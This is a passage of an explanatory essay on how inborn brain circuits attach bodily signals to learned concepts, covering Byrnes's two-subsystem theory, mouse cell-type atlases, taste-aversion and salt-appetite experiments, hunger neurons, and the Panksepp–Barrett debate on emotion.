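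### Byrnes's two subsystems

Planning to visit a restaurant doesn't involve tasting food, but ordinary reinforcement learning can still give the plan a value because restaurants lead to food. That single value isn't enough to determine whether the body should salivate, flinch or run. Steven Byrnes's theory tries to explain how a learned thought triggers the right inborn reaction.

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems based on whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their early outputs are useless and experience makes them useful. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, builds the world model and produces thoughts, including plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn rules and supplies rewards, but it has no concept of things like restaurants, debts or colleagues.

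Trained predictors connect the learned model to the steering subsystem. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors and expects them to be mainly in and around the striatum. According to an essay in Asterisk, each one learns to predict a particular signal in the steering subsystem, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. One might predict goosebumps, and another might predict running from a predator. One predicts valence, which is how good or bad the thought counts as for the animal at that moment.

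Here is how this could work when a hungry person thinks of going to a bakery:

1. The cortex produces the thought of walking to the bakery and buying a bun.
2. The predictors receive the pattern of activity that makes up this thought. The ones for salivating and for sweet food respond strongly, the one for flinching hardly at all, and the valence predictor gives a moderately good score.
3. The steering subsystem combines these forecasts with what it receives from the body. A fixed rule, roughly "if food is coming and energy is low, this is good", produces a high valence and some saliva. The high valence keeps the thought in mind, and the person sets off. After a large lunch, the same forecasts would produce a lower valence, and the thought would probably give way to another.
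4. If the person eats the bun, signals from the mouth and gut confirm the forecast. If the bakery has closed down, no food arrives, and the predictors weaken their connections to the cells that misled them.

This sequence works without the genome specifying which neurons represent the bakery. Each predictor starts with inputs from many cells in the learning subsystem. When the person eats, an inborn circuit signals that this was a time to salivate, and the salivation predictor strengthens its connections to cells that were active just beforehand. After enough visits, the cells that have come to represent the bakery will activate the predictor. The genome has to specify only where the predictor's output goes and which signal corrects it, and both are in the inborn part of the brain, where the layout is predictable.

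This is a version of the search by example from the discussion of Turner's essay, except that the genome stores no pictures, because the body's reactions label the examples as they occur. The labelling circuits can be simple because they respond after the event. For example, a circuit that detects a blow to the face is much easier to build than one that detects that a blow is coming.

Byrnes's theory also fills the gap in Kulveit's account of the lion. A lion becomes linked to the response to predators, and rotten meat to nausea, because a separate signal corrects each predictor. But something inborn has to produce the first reaction, or there would be nothing to learn from. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem has its own senses, which can trigger that reaction. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, responds to movement, faces and threats without needing the cortex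 to process them first. In mice, it can set off an escape when a dark shape grows larger overhead. The discussion under *The short term predictor*, a post in Byrnes's series, suggests that genes could also preset some of a predictor's connections, so that it triggers flinching from birth and improves with practice.

Sometimes the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own and acts on the forecast alone. For example, a person may flinch only because they expected to, which makes the forecast come true. Byrnes's predictors learn from independent evidence, such as pain or food, and not from these episodes, so a mistaken forecast could last a long time in someone who always avoids the situation that would correct it.

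Some findings in animals fit the theory. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, the part of its brain that learns associations. Many separate predictors would need this sort of wiring. Young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise it, and some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. So a reward signal can depend on a comparison with something the animal has learned. Neither finding shows that mammals have predictors of the kind Byrnes describes, and Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

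The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is also in dispute. Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that most evolutionary psychologists, who believe that the cortex contains inborn modules, would probably reject it. The predictors would still be useful if the cortex had a good deal of inborn structure, as long as genes could not fix the location of concepts such as "bakery".

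### What the variety of cell types can show

If the steering subsystem contains many separate inborn rules, it might need many kinds of cell to carry them out. Two atlases of the mouse brain allow a rough check. Both sort millions of individual cells into clusters according to which genes are active in them. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters, with the largest numbers in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex and its close relatives, such as the hippocampus, had only an intermediate number, although together they are 4 to 15 times the size of the other major structures. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,998 clusters, with the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two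 lower parts of the brainstem.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that Byrnes's division explains this pattern. A learning system can grow by repeating the same units, much as engineers can enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. Inborn behaviours, by contrast, each need their own circuitry. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit that times the contractions of dozens of muscles and coordinates them with breathing. In the mouse data, the number of cell types rises much more steeply with neuron count in the steering regions than in the learning regions.

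The atlases show that the genome specifies a great deal of detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This counts against the idea that inborn drives must be few and crude because genes can hold only simple instructions. But the atlases don't show what the cells do. A swallowing circuit needs special cells whether or not it sends a reward to the cortex, so counting cell types can't distinguish reflex circuits from reward circuits. Experiments that stimulate particular cells are more informative. Chen and Macosko list rodent studies in which activating specific groups of cells produced thirst, itch or nausea.

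There are also problems with the count. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. They also found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have more clusters than the cortex, but that these clusters differ less from one another. Chen and Macosko think that evolution keeps adding new cell types to the steering regions, whereas Yao and colleagues suggest that the regions responsible for survival are older and have changed little, while those responsible for flexible behaviour have diversified faster.

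There is less data on primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* notes the great variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem but covers only small samples of them. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that, in people, an unusually varied population of neurons is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain.

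Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support for his theory. They also led the work on one of the atlases. The atlas measurements don't depend on the theory, but other theories can explain them equally well. In Stephan and colleagues' theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the fixed expectations, and a brain with many of these would presumably need many kinds of cell there too.

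### Rewards and predictions compared

For a single bodily variable, the two accounts can be almost the same. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive is what active inference calls surprise. They assume that natural selection has given each species a probability p(h) of being at each level h, and that this probability falls as the drive rises:

p(h) ∝ e^(−D(h)), so −ln p(h) = D(h) + a constant

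If the drive is the squared distance from 100, p(h) is a bell curve centred on 100. Surprise under this distribution is the same quadratic penalty that Stephan and colleagues use, apart from a constant and a scaling factor that don't change the order of outcomes. On both accounts, 90 is better than 85, and 95 and 105 are equally good. An experimenter who measures only which levels an animal prefers can't tell which account is right.

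The accounts disagree when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier example of active inference, an animal preferred being fed to being hungry by 0.9 to 0.1. Foraging gave it an 80 per cent chance of food and scored 0.04, where lower is better. If the animal also has a store that is certain to feed it, the store scores 0.11, so the animal goes foraging, even though it will go hungry one time in five. An option scores better if the animal would learn something from it, and it would learn nothing from the store. With a stronger preference, of 0.99 to 0.01, the store scores 0.01 and foraging scores 0.43, so the animal takes the certain meal. An animal that maximises homeostatic reward takes the certain meal in both cases.

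Homeostatic reinforcement learning does not include curiosity of this kind. An animal that plans ahead will still give something up for information that leads to better meals later, but it won't value information for its own sake. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for exploring, which they regard as compatible with the theory. Byrnes similarly lists curiosity among the drives the steering subsystem probably supplies. This makes a decisive test harder to design. If animals gave up food for information they could never use, that would count against the theory without a curiosity reward, but a theorist could then explain the result by adding one of the right size.

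The two theories also differ over whether goals are beliefs. In active inference the goal is a probability distribution, whereas in Byrnes's theory a cortex without a steering subsystem would learn what the world is like but have no goals. Byrnes compares it to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes's theory still relies heavily on prediction, because the cortex's steering depends on forecasts of salivation and valence that evidence can correct. The rules that respond to those forecasts, however, are not predictions. Together, the rules and forecasts meet the previous section's requirement for a target that learning can't rewrite and an estimate that learning keeps accurate, without needing an expectation that resists evidence.

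Keramati and Gutkin think their model and the free-energy theory, on which active inference is based, differ partly in their level of explanation. They describe the free-energy theory as an account of what the brain achieves, and their own model as an account of the procedure it uses. In their model, the brain must calculate a reward before learned behaviour can correct a bodily deficit, whereas in the free-energy theory reward is redundant.

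Like the prediction account, the reward account can become circular. Keramati and Gutkin point out that theorists often say animals seek reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek. For temperature or salt, researchers can avoid this by measuring the body's set point independently of behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues extend the theory to money, citing a suggestion that people's financial goals act as set points. Unless someone can measure a financial set point apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, this explanation is as circular as one that relies on a prior that "brains don't like to be alone".

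Most of Keramati and Gutkin's predictions would distinguish their model from older theories, but not from active inference. For example, their model predicts a short burst of rapid pressing when an animal is pressing a lever for food and each portion suddenly shrinks from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. Older models, in which the animal responds only when it falls below its set point, predict a direct change from a slow steady rate to a fast one. Their model also predicts that animals can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming, whereas some theories of allostasis allow only reflexes such as shivering. An active inference agent with a good model of the lever might well behave in both of these ways.

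A sudden change in an animal's needs would be more revealing. The simplest reward learners store a value for each action in each bodily state they have experienced, so in a new state they must try the action again to learn its value. An active inference agent forecasts the outcome and compares it with what the body needs now, so its behaviour should change at once. A reward learner can adapt as quickly only if it has a world model and calculates the reward of imagined outcomes, as Byrnes's theory requires. Experimenters have tested for this ability by making rats crave salt for the first time.

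## How does a bodily signal attach to something learned and change what it does?

Making rats crave salt tests whether a new need can change the value of something they already know about. The value can change only if the animal has already linked that thing to its effect on the body. Food poisoning shows most clearly how such a link forms. An animal that falls ill just once after eating something new will often avoid the taste from then on, even if the illness begins hours after the meal. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion.

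In Byrnes's theory, a predictor strengthens its connections to cells that were active just before the body reacted. This makes it hard to explain how a mouse's brain picks out food as the cause of sickness, because the mouse has seen, smelled and done many other things between eating and feeling sick.

### How illness finds the right flavour

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave thirsty mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid. The flavour was new to some mice, while others had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes after the drink, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill. When the mice could choose between the flavour and plain water two days later, those that had been new to the flavour strongly avoided it, but those that already knew it still preferred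 it.

Zimmerman and colleagues followed individual cells in the central amygdala while mice drank a new flavour, became ill and later tasted it again. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the cells and water activated 11 per cent. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17 per cent. Almost all the cells became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so the brain doesn't link the flavour to the later illness by keeping the flavour cells firing.

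The illness signal reaches these cells from neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. These neurons produce a peptide called CGRP. When the researchers switched on the CGRP neurons with light half an hour after the drink, the cells that had responded to the new flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water hardly did. Lithium chloride had the same effect. The flavour cells that responded most strongly to the CGRP neurons also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mice tasted it again. If no illness followed a new flavour, fewer cells responded to it as it became familiar, and the overall pattern came to resemble the response to water.

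Switching on the CGRP neurons was enough to make healthy mice avoid a new flavour, though not a familiar one. Destroying these neurons impaired learning, and illness no longer preferentially activated the flavour cells. Blocking only their connections to the central amygdala, and only during illness, weakened learning but didn't abolish it, so other pathways must contribute.

This is close to what binding requires. No mouse gene encodes the flavour of grape Kool-Aid, but the illness signal doesn't have to be aimed at the cells that represent it. The signal can go to much of the amygdala, as long as the cells that recently responded to a new flavour are easier to excite than their neighbours. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme protein kinase A could make them so. New flavours, but not familiar ones, raise its activity, which sets off chemical changes that can make neurons more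 excitable. The rise lasts only tens of seconds, but its later effects presumably last much longer. They haven't shown that the enzyme causes the reactivation. It's also unclear how selective the reactivation would be if the mouse had recently tasted several flavours, since the recordings compared the new flavour only with water.

### What illness attaches to

Animals learn to associate illness with some things more easily than with others. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour, but not the light and noise. Rats that received electric shocks did the opposite. Rats seem to be biased towards linking sickness with something they ate or drank. Genes could build in this bias by favouring connections between the pathways for taste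 and illness, without specifying any particular food. But the experiment alone can't show that the bias is inborn, because adult rats could already have learned that tastes come before feelings in the gut.

The CGRP neurons also have a role before any illness begins. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, recorded them while hungry mice drank a liquid food. About 23 per cent became active within seconds of the first lick. Lithium chloride later activated 43 per cent, and only 4 per cent responded to both. Silencing the CGRP neurons during a meal didn't change how much the mice ate, although earlier work had suggested these neurons help end meals.

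Silencing these CGRP neurons while mice drank a new sweetener did prevent learning, even though the neurons worked normally during the illness that followed. The mice drank just as much of the sweetener at first but didn't develop the usual aversion. So some CGRP neurons signal that the animal is eating, others signal that it is ill, and learning seems to need both. Jarvie and colleagues suggest that the eating signal may prepare cells in the amygdala for later reactivation. The eating signal alone can't explain why illness attaches to tastes rather than lights, because Garcia and Koelling's rats were also drinking when they saw the light. It also doesn't mark flavours as new, because these neurons respond to familiar foods too.

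Zimmerman and colleagues presumably removed both signals when they destroyed the CGRP neurons, so the damage could have impaired learning at either stage. Their other experiment, which blocked the connections only during illness, is better evidence that the later signal matters.

### How a new need changes an old cue

Taste aversion shows how a bodily event can give a neutral or pleasant thing a bad value. But an animal's needs change, and a learned value may no longer suit them. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether rats could reverse a learned value without experiencing the outcome again.

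Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared with a sound and was always followed by a squirt of water, three times as salty as the sea, straight into the rat's mouth. Another was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The squirts came whether or not the rats pressed the levers. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

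After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of severe salt shortage, a state new to these rats. The next day the levers appeared without any squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

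The rats had always found this solution disgusting, so if they had stored only a single value for the lever, they would have stayed away from it until they tasted the salt again. They must have remembered that the lever meant salt, not just something unpleasant. Later that day they tasted the solution and mostly seemed to like it. Several days afterwards, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction even though they hadn't tasted such strong salt again, so their response followed their present need rather than their latest experience.

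*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals about reward. In rats newly short of salt, the tone paired with salt produced at least as much firing as the tone paired with sugar, before the rats had tasted salt in that state. Dayan and Berridge point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014) that a rat can't walk up to a tone, so the firing wasn't just a by-product of approaching the cue.

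The main doubt is whether being short of salt was entirely new to the rats. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes suggests that they may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that their feed may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have learned a weak version of the rule and extended it to the squirts. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an inborn rule but worth checking.

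### Why a multiplier can't turn disgust into desire

Robinson and Berridge explain their result with a theory of incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue attractive and hard to ignore. The theory separates wanting something from liking it. Wanting depends on both what an animal has learned and its state when it meets the cue. Zhang and colleagues express this as:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

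- sₜ is the current situation, such as the appearance of the lever, and Ṽ(sₜ) is its incentive salience.
- rₜ is the learned value of the reward that goes with it, which is negative for something unpleasant.
- κ is a positive number that represents the current state of the relevant need. It is 1 if the need is the same as during learning, more than 1 if the need has grown and less than 1 if it has shrunk.
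- V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of the situation that comes next, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.
- r̃ combines the learned value with the need, either by multiplying (κ × rₜ) or by adding (rₜ + log κ).

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3, nothing of value follows, and the shortage of salt raises κ to 5. Multiplying the learned value by κ gives −6.5, so the lever should repel the rat even more. A positive multiplier can never make a negative number positive. Adding the natural logarithm of κ, about 1.61, to the learned value instead gives 0.31, so the lever becomes attractive. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the lever keeps its learned value.

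Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the animal's ranking too. If weak, medium and strong salt have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes strong salt the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, so all three become attractive and weak salt stays the best. Zhang and colleagues prefer addition because, when a need changes the value of a whole family of tastes, the animal's favorite often stays the same.

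The equation describes the reversal better than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a need only strengthens or weakens a cue and addition when the sign reverses, so a theorist has to know whether the sign reverses before choosing between them. They also give each need its own κ, which explains why a shortage of salt didn't change how rats responded to the sugar lever, but the equation doesn't explain how the brain matches cues to needs. Homeostatic reinforcement learning avoids the choice between adding and multiplying, because the sign of its reward depends on whether the outcome brings the body closer to its set point. But a rat that sees the lever still has to think of salt before it can apply such a rule.

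Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats used a model of the world, at least to know which taste each lever predicted. But predicting the taste isn't enough if the animal then values it from memory, because these rats had only bad memories of strong salt. Something has to give the predicted salt a good value based on a need the rat has never felt before. In Byrnes's account, this is done by an inborn rule that salt is good when the body is short of it.

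Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a simpler mechanism. Their model learns a separate value for each kind of reward, then adds the values together after weighting each one by the current need:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Here Vᵢ(x) is how much of reward i the animal expects from situation x, and mᵢ is the weight that its current need gives that reward. If the lever predicts 1 unit of salt and the weight on salt is −1, the lever is worth −1. If a shortage changes the weight to 2, the lever is worth 2. Multiplying works in this model because the animal has stored "salt is coming" rather than "something bad is coming". But in this simple form, changing the weight's sign also reverses whether the animal prefers weak or strong salt, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

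The model needs no planning. Millidge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. The model also shows that an animal might only have to learn separate forecasts of salt, food and water for a new need to take effect, provided that each forecast is linked to the right need.

### When a new need fails to change a plan

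In other experiments, animals with a new need behaved as if they didn't know what would satisfy it. Byrnes describes one by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

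Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, before the lever and chain were introduced. In the test, these rats strongly favoured the lever. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the rats had to learn from experience how good the drink was when they were thirsty.

The explanation may be partly that salt is special. Running short of it can kill, so natural selection may have given rats a ready-made rule for salt but not for sugar water. That can't be the whole explanation, because in earlier experiments cited by Robinson and Berridge, rats newly short of salt also had to taste it in that state before they would pursue actions that obtained it. Robinson and Berridge, and later Dayan and Berridge, think a need can directly change how a rat responds to a cue such as the salt lever, whereas choosing an action may depend on remembering how good its outcome was.

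Byrnes thinks the delay matters more. Robinson and Berridge's lever came out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to a food or drink dispenser, open its flap and start to eat or drink. In Byrnes's theory, forecasts of specific bodily events, such as tasting salt, fade quickly for events more than a few seconds or steps away. The general forecast of valence reaches much further, but it comes from past experience and can't reflect a need the animal has never had. So a rat looking at the lever may know that a drink will follow, but the inborn circuit that makes drinks good when the rat is thirsty never receives that information.

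On a trip to Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he was close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The aversion had formed overnight, but it hadn't affected his plan to find more.

The best evidence for Byrnes's explanation is a detail Balleine noticed in the first of these studies, published in 1992. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but didn't then open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but often opened the flap. Both are actions, but only opening the flap, which was closer to the food, reflected the animal's present need. Smell might explain this, since the food was just behind the flap. But a more careful study in 1995 also found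 that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions with almost immediate results, and more for those with later ones.

This fits poorly with a simple division between cues and actions, though a defender could say that a rat opening the flap is responding to the flap as a cue. A cleaner test would keep Robinson and Berridge's levers but add a gap of several seconds before the salt. If Byrnes is right, the sudden attraction should weaken a good deal. The attraction should mostly remain if it depends on the lever being a cue, as long as the rats still learn what the lever predicts.

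In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, rats newly short of salt pressed a lever more, even though the salt was some steps away. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had one door with salt water behind it and another with plain water. For some rats, the lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt door opened by itself. During the test the lever was disconnected, and both groups pressed it equally often. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself reminded the rats of salt and made them eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to do. If so, the new need gave them energy without directing them to the action that had produced salt, and the result does not count against Byrnes, even though it seems to at first.

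These failures also matter for active inference, because an active inference agent should favour the drink lever as soon as it becomes thirsty. A defender could reply that the rats' model was incomplete, because they had never learned that sugar water relieves thirst. This fits the finding that when the sugar water was weaker, rats favoured it without any incentive learning, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had always drunk when thirsty. But Robinson and Berridge's rats had never experienced salt relieving a shortage either, and they approached the lever at once. The defender would need to add an inborn link between the taste of salt and the need for it, and then explain why that link changes how rats respond to a lever that predicts salt but often doesn't change whether they perform an action that earns it.

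Byrnes is cautious about the timing explanation, which may apply less well to people, since just thinking of watermelon probably made Dickinson feel sick after he had gagged on it. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes accepts that some human forecasts of bodily events seem to reach further ahead than the explanation first suggested. Byrnes also says that such experiments usually allow several explanations, and ranks the experiments below studies that trace or stimulate particular neurons.

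### How hunger changes the response to a food cue

Researchers can create a need by stimulating neurons, without depriving the animal of anything. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice with two tones. After one tone a mouse could get food by poking its nose into one port, and after the other it could get water from a second port. Hungry mice responded mainly to the food tone and thirsty mice mainly to the water tone.

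The researchers then gave well-fed mice a drug that switched on the AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that normally become active when an animal goes without food. The mice completed 65 per cent of the food trials, compared with 22 per cent before. The average response of their dopamine neurons to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05 standard deviations above normal activity. Their response to the water tone went from 1.93 to 1.45, a difference that could be due to chance. The mice had eaten as much as they wanted, so the change came from the hunger neurons and not from a lack of energy.

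Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones (72 per cent in hungry mice). This suggests that hunger doesn't make dopamine neurons more excitable in general, since that would have strengthened the response to water too. Mamaligas and colleagues infer that the selection probably happens before the signal reaches these cells. The AgRP neurons don't connect directly to the dopamine neurons, and the route between them is unknown. It may pass through another part of the hypothalamus, or hunger may change how the brain processes food cues at an early stage.

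The overlap in these recordings also counts against the simplest version of the model by Millidge and colleagues, in which each dopamine neuron handles one kind of reward. A version in which each neuron handles a mixture could fit the recordings better. Millidge and colleagues did find some neurons that favoured food and others that favoured juice, but their data covered only 19 neurons, all from one monkey.

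The dopamine response can also fall without new learning. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release in rats soon after they had eaten their fill, before the cue and the food were paired again. This is the reverse of the salt result, because here a need disappears.

However, AgRP neurons fall silent within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, often before it has taken a bite, so their activity doesn't simply track hunger. To find out how they could still make the animal eat, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, switched the neurons on for an hour in well-fed mice with no food available, then switched them off and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast. In another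 test, the mice worked hard at a lever to get food. Even one minute of stimulation increased how much they ate, and a half-hour delay before food arrived reduced the effect only modestly. Some other part of the brain must therefore keep a record of the recent hunger signal. If κ or mᵢ corresponds to anything in the brain, it can't be just the current activity of the AgRP neurons.

Thirst seems to work differently. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice for an hour before giving them water, the mice drank no more than usual. They drank heavily only if the stimulation continued while water was available. Evolution may have connected each need to behaviour in its own way, so combining experiments on salt, food and water into one account could mislead.

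It's also unclear how much of the behaviour depends on dopamine. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons rose sharply when salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas these neurons supply with dopamine, didn't change animals' appetite for salt. At least for salt, the dopamine response may reflect a need that guides behaviour by another route.

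This evidence is much stronger than Kulveit's example of noticing the body's reaction to an armed stranger. Experimenters chose the grape drink, the metal lever and the tones, so the genome can't have contained a description of any of them, yet signals of illness, salt shortage and hunger each changed how animals responded to the relevant one. The link is specific enough for hunger to strengthen a food cue without strengthening a water cue. But it is incomplete, since a thirsty rat may know which lever brings a drink and still not favour it until it has had that drink while thirsty.

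## Which parts of the link are inborn, and which does the cortex learn?

A mouse has to learn what grape Kool-Aid tastes like but not how to feel ill, and it is less clear how much of the link between the two is inborn. Affective neuroscientists, who study how brains produce emotion, have argued about a version of this question for decades, though mostly about fear and anger rather than thirst. Jaak Panksepp, who named the field, held that all mammals are born with several distinct emotional systems below the cortex. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who also helped develop the theory that the cortex predicts the body, holds that people construct emotions from bodily sensations, predictions and learned concepts. If Panksepp was right, fear and anger are inborn, and mammals mainly learn what to be afraid of or angry at. If Barrett is right, less of emotion is inborn and more of it depends on the learned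 model.

### Panksepp's case

Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, listed seven systems, capitalised to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. His main method was to electrically stimulate a small site deep in an animal's brain. If this produced a complete, recognisable pattern of emotional behaviour, he tested whether the animal would work to turn the stimulation on or off.

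*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes Panksepp's early experiments on rats. Electric current at some brain sites made a rat attack another rat angrily, while current at other sites made it bite a mouse quietly, as a predator would. The rats worked to stop the current that produced the angry attack and to get more of the current that produced the quiet bite. The current therefore did more than move their muscles, since the rats treated one state as bad and the other as good without being trained with food or pain.

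Experiments on cats suggest that higher parts of the system work through lower ones. Researchers produced rage by stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. Stimulating the amygdala no longer produced rage after damage to the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray, but stimulating the periaqueductal gray still did after damage to both the amygdala and the hypothalamus. So the amygdala, where mice link flavours to illness, seems to need inborn circuits lower down to produce at least some of its effects.

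Animals also keep many emotional behaviours after losing the cortex. Davis and Montag summarise a review of rats that had their cortex removed soon after birth. These rats grew to nearly normal weight and could groom and defend themselves, and six out of eight females raised their litters successfully. Panksepp's group found that such rats still play. They pinned each other down less often and for less time, but further experiments suggested that clumsiness and a poorer sense of touch caused this. When sixteen graduate students watched a pair of young rats for half an hour and had to say which one had no cortex, most chose the wrong rat.

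The rats in the review also froze when they returned to a cage where another rat had attacked them. They must have learned this response, so at least some binding doesn't need a cortex.

The most striking human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with almost no cortex. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, whom Davis and Montag quote, describes them smiling, laughing, fussing, arching their backs and crying in situations that suit these reactions. This doesn't show what the children feel, since they can't describe it. Some of them have remnants of cortex, and a brain that develops without most of its cortex may use its lower parts in unusual ways. But these children are unlikely to have learned the concepts that Barrett's theory requires for emotion, so either their reactions don't need those concepts or they aren't emotions in Barrett's sense.

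Panksepp thought that few things trigger the inborn systems at first. According to his *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007), a rat's fear system initially responds only to things like pain, sudden sounds and the smell of cats. The rat comes to fear the sight of a cat only after something has threatened it. In *Additional Corrections for Barrett et al. (2007)*, Panksepp suggested that inborn emotions "may allow higher brain regions to conceptualize what is really important". This is close to Kulveit's proposal, but with emotional circuits in place of bodily variables.

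Panksepp thought the cortex starts out essentially blank. As evidence, Davis and Montag cite an experiment in which surgeons redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part learned to process vision. Mice with similar rewiring could learn to fear a visual signal, so an inborn fear response can still attach to a learned cue when the cortex has developed unusually. Davis and Montag also argue that the cortex has no inborn specialisations because a single gene drove much of its expansion in humans. This doesn't follow, because other genes could still give the larger cortex specialised wiring.

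Panksepp described the emotional systems as ancient layers beneath a newer cortex, which has the same problem as MacLean's triune brain. But the experiments show where the circuits are, and that finding doesn't depend on which part of the brain evolved first.

### Barrett's case

If one inborn circuit produced fear, there should be a recognisable pattern in brain scans, or in heart and skin responses. Barrett reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that researchers had not consistently found such patterns. In *Of Mice and Men*, Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues argued that it was no longer useful to assume that anger, sadness and fear are natural categories.

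Panksepp agreed that brain scans, taken together, did not clearly support many of the emotions that psychologists call basic, but he blamed the method. People have to lie still in a scanner, so they can't sob, play or lash out. The most common kind of scan works best for brief events, and the circuits he had in mind are tightly packed, overlapping and slow to fire. He preferred an older method that lets people get into a strong emotional state before the scan begins. In one such study, people relived sad, frightening, infuriating or happy events from their own lives. Each emotion activated distinct regions below the cortex, while many parts of the cortex became less active. But people produced these emotions by remembering, so something they had learned must have engaged the deeper regions. We can't tell from the scans whether those regions then produced the feeling or only the bodily reactions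 that go with it.

Barrett's own account starts with the regulation of the body. *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain* (Katsumi, Theriault and colleagues, 2022), which Barrett co-wrote, proposes that the brain continually groups the present situation with similar past ones. Each grouping serves as a prediction that prepares the body for what is coming and gives meaning to the sensations that follow. A pounding heart could then be part of fear on a dark street and part of excitement at a concert.

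On this view, emotions are built from quite simple feelings. Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist argue in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect* that the nervous system compresses a vast number of signals from the organs into a rough summary of the body's state. They suggest that this summary gives rise to two qualities of feeling: how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and how stirred up or calm. They acknowledge that scientists don't yet know how signals from the body become feelings.

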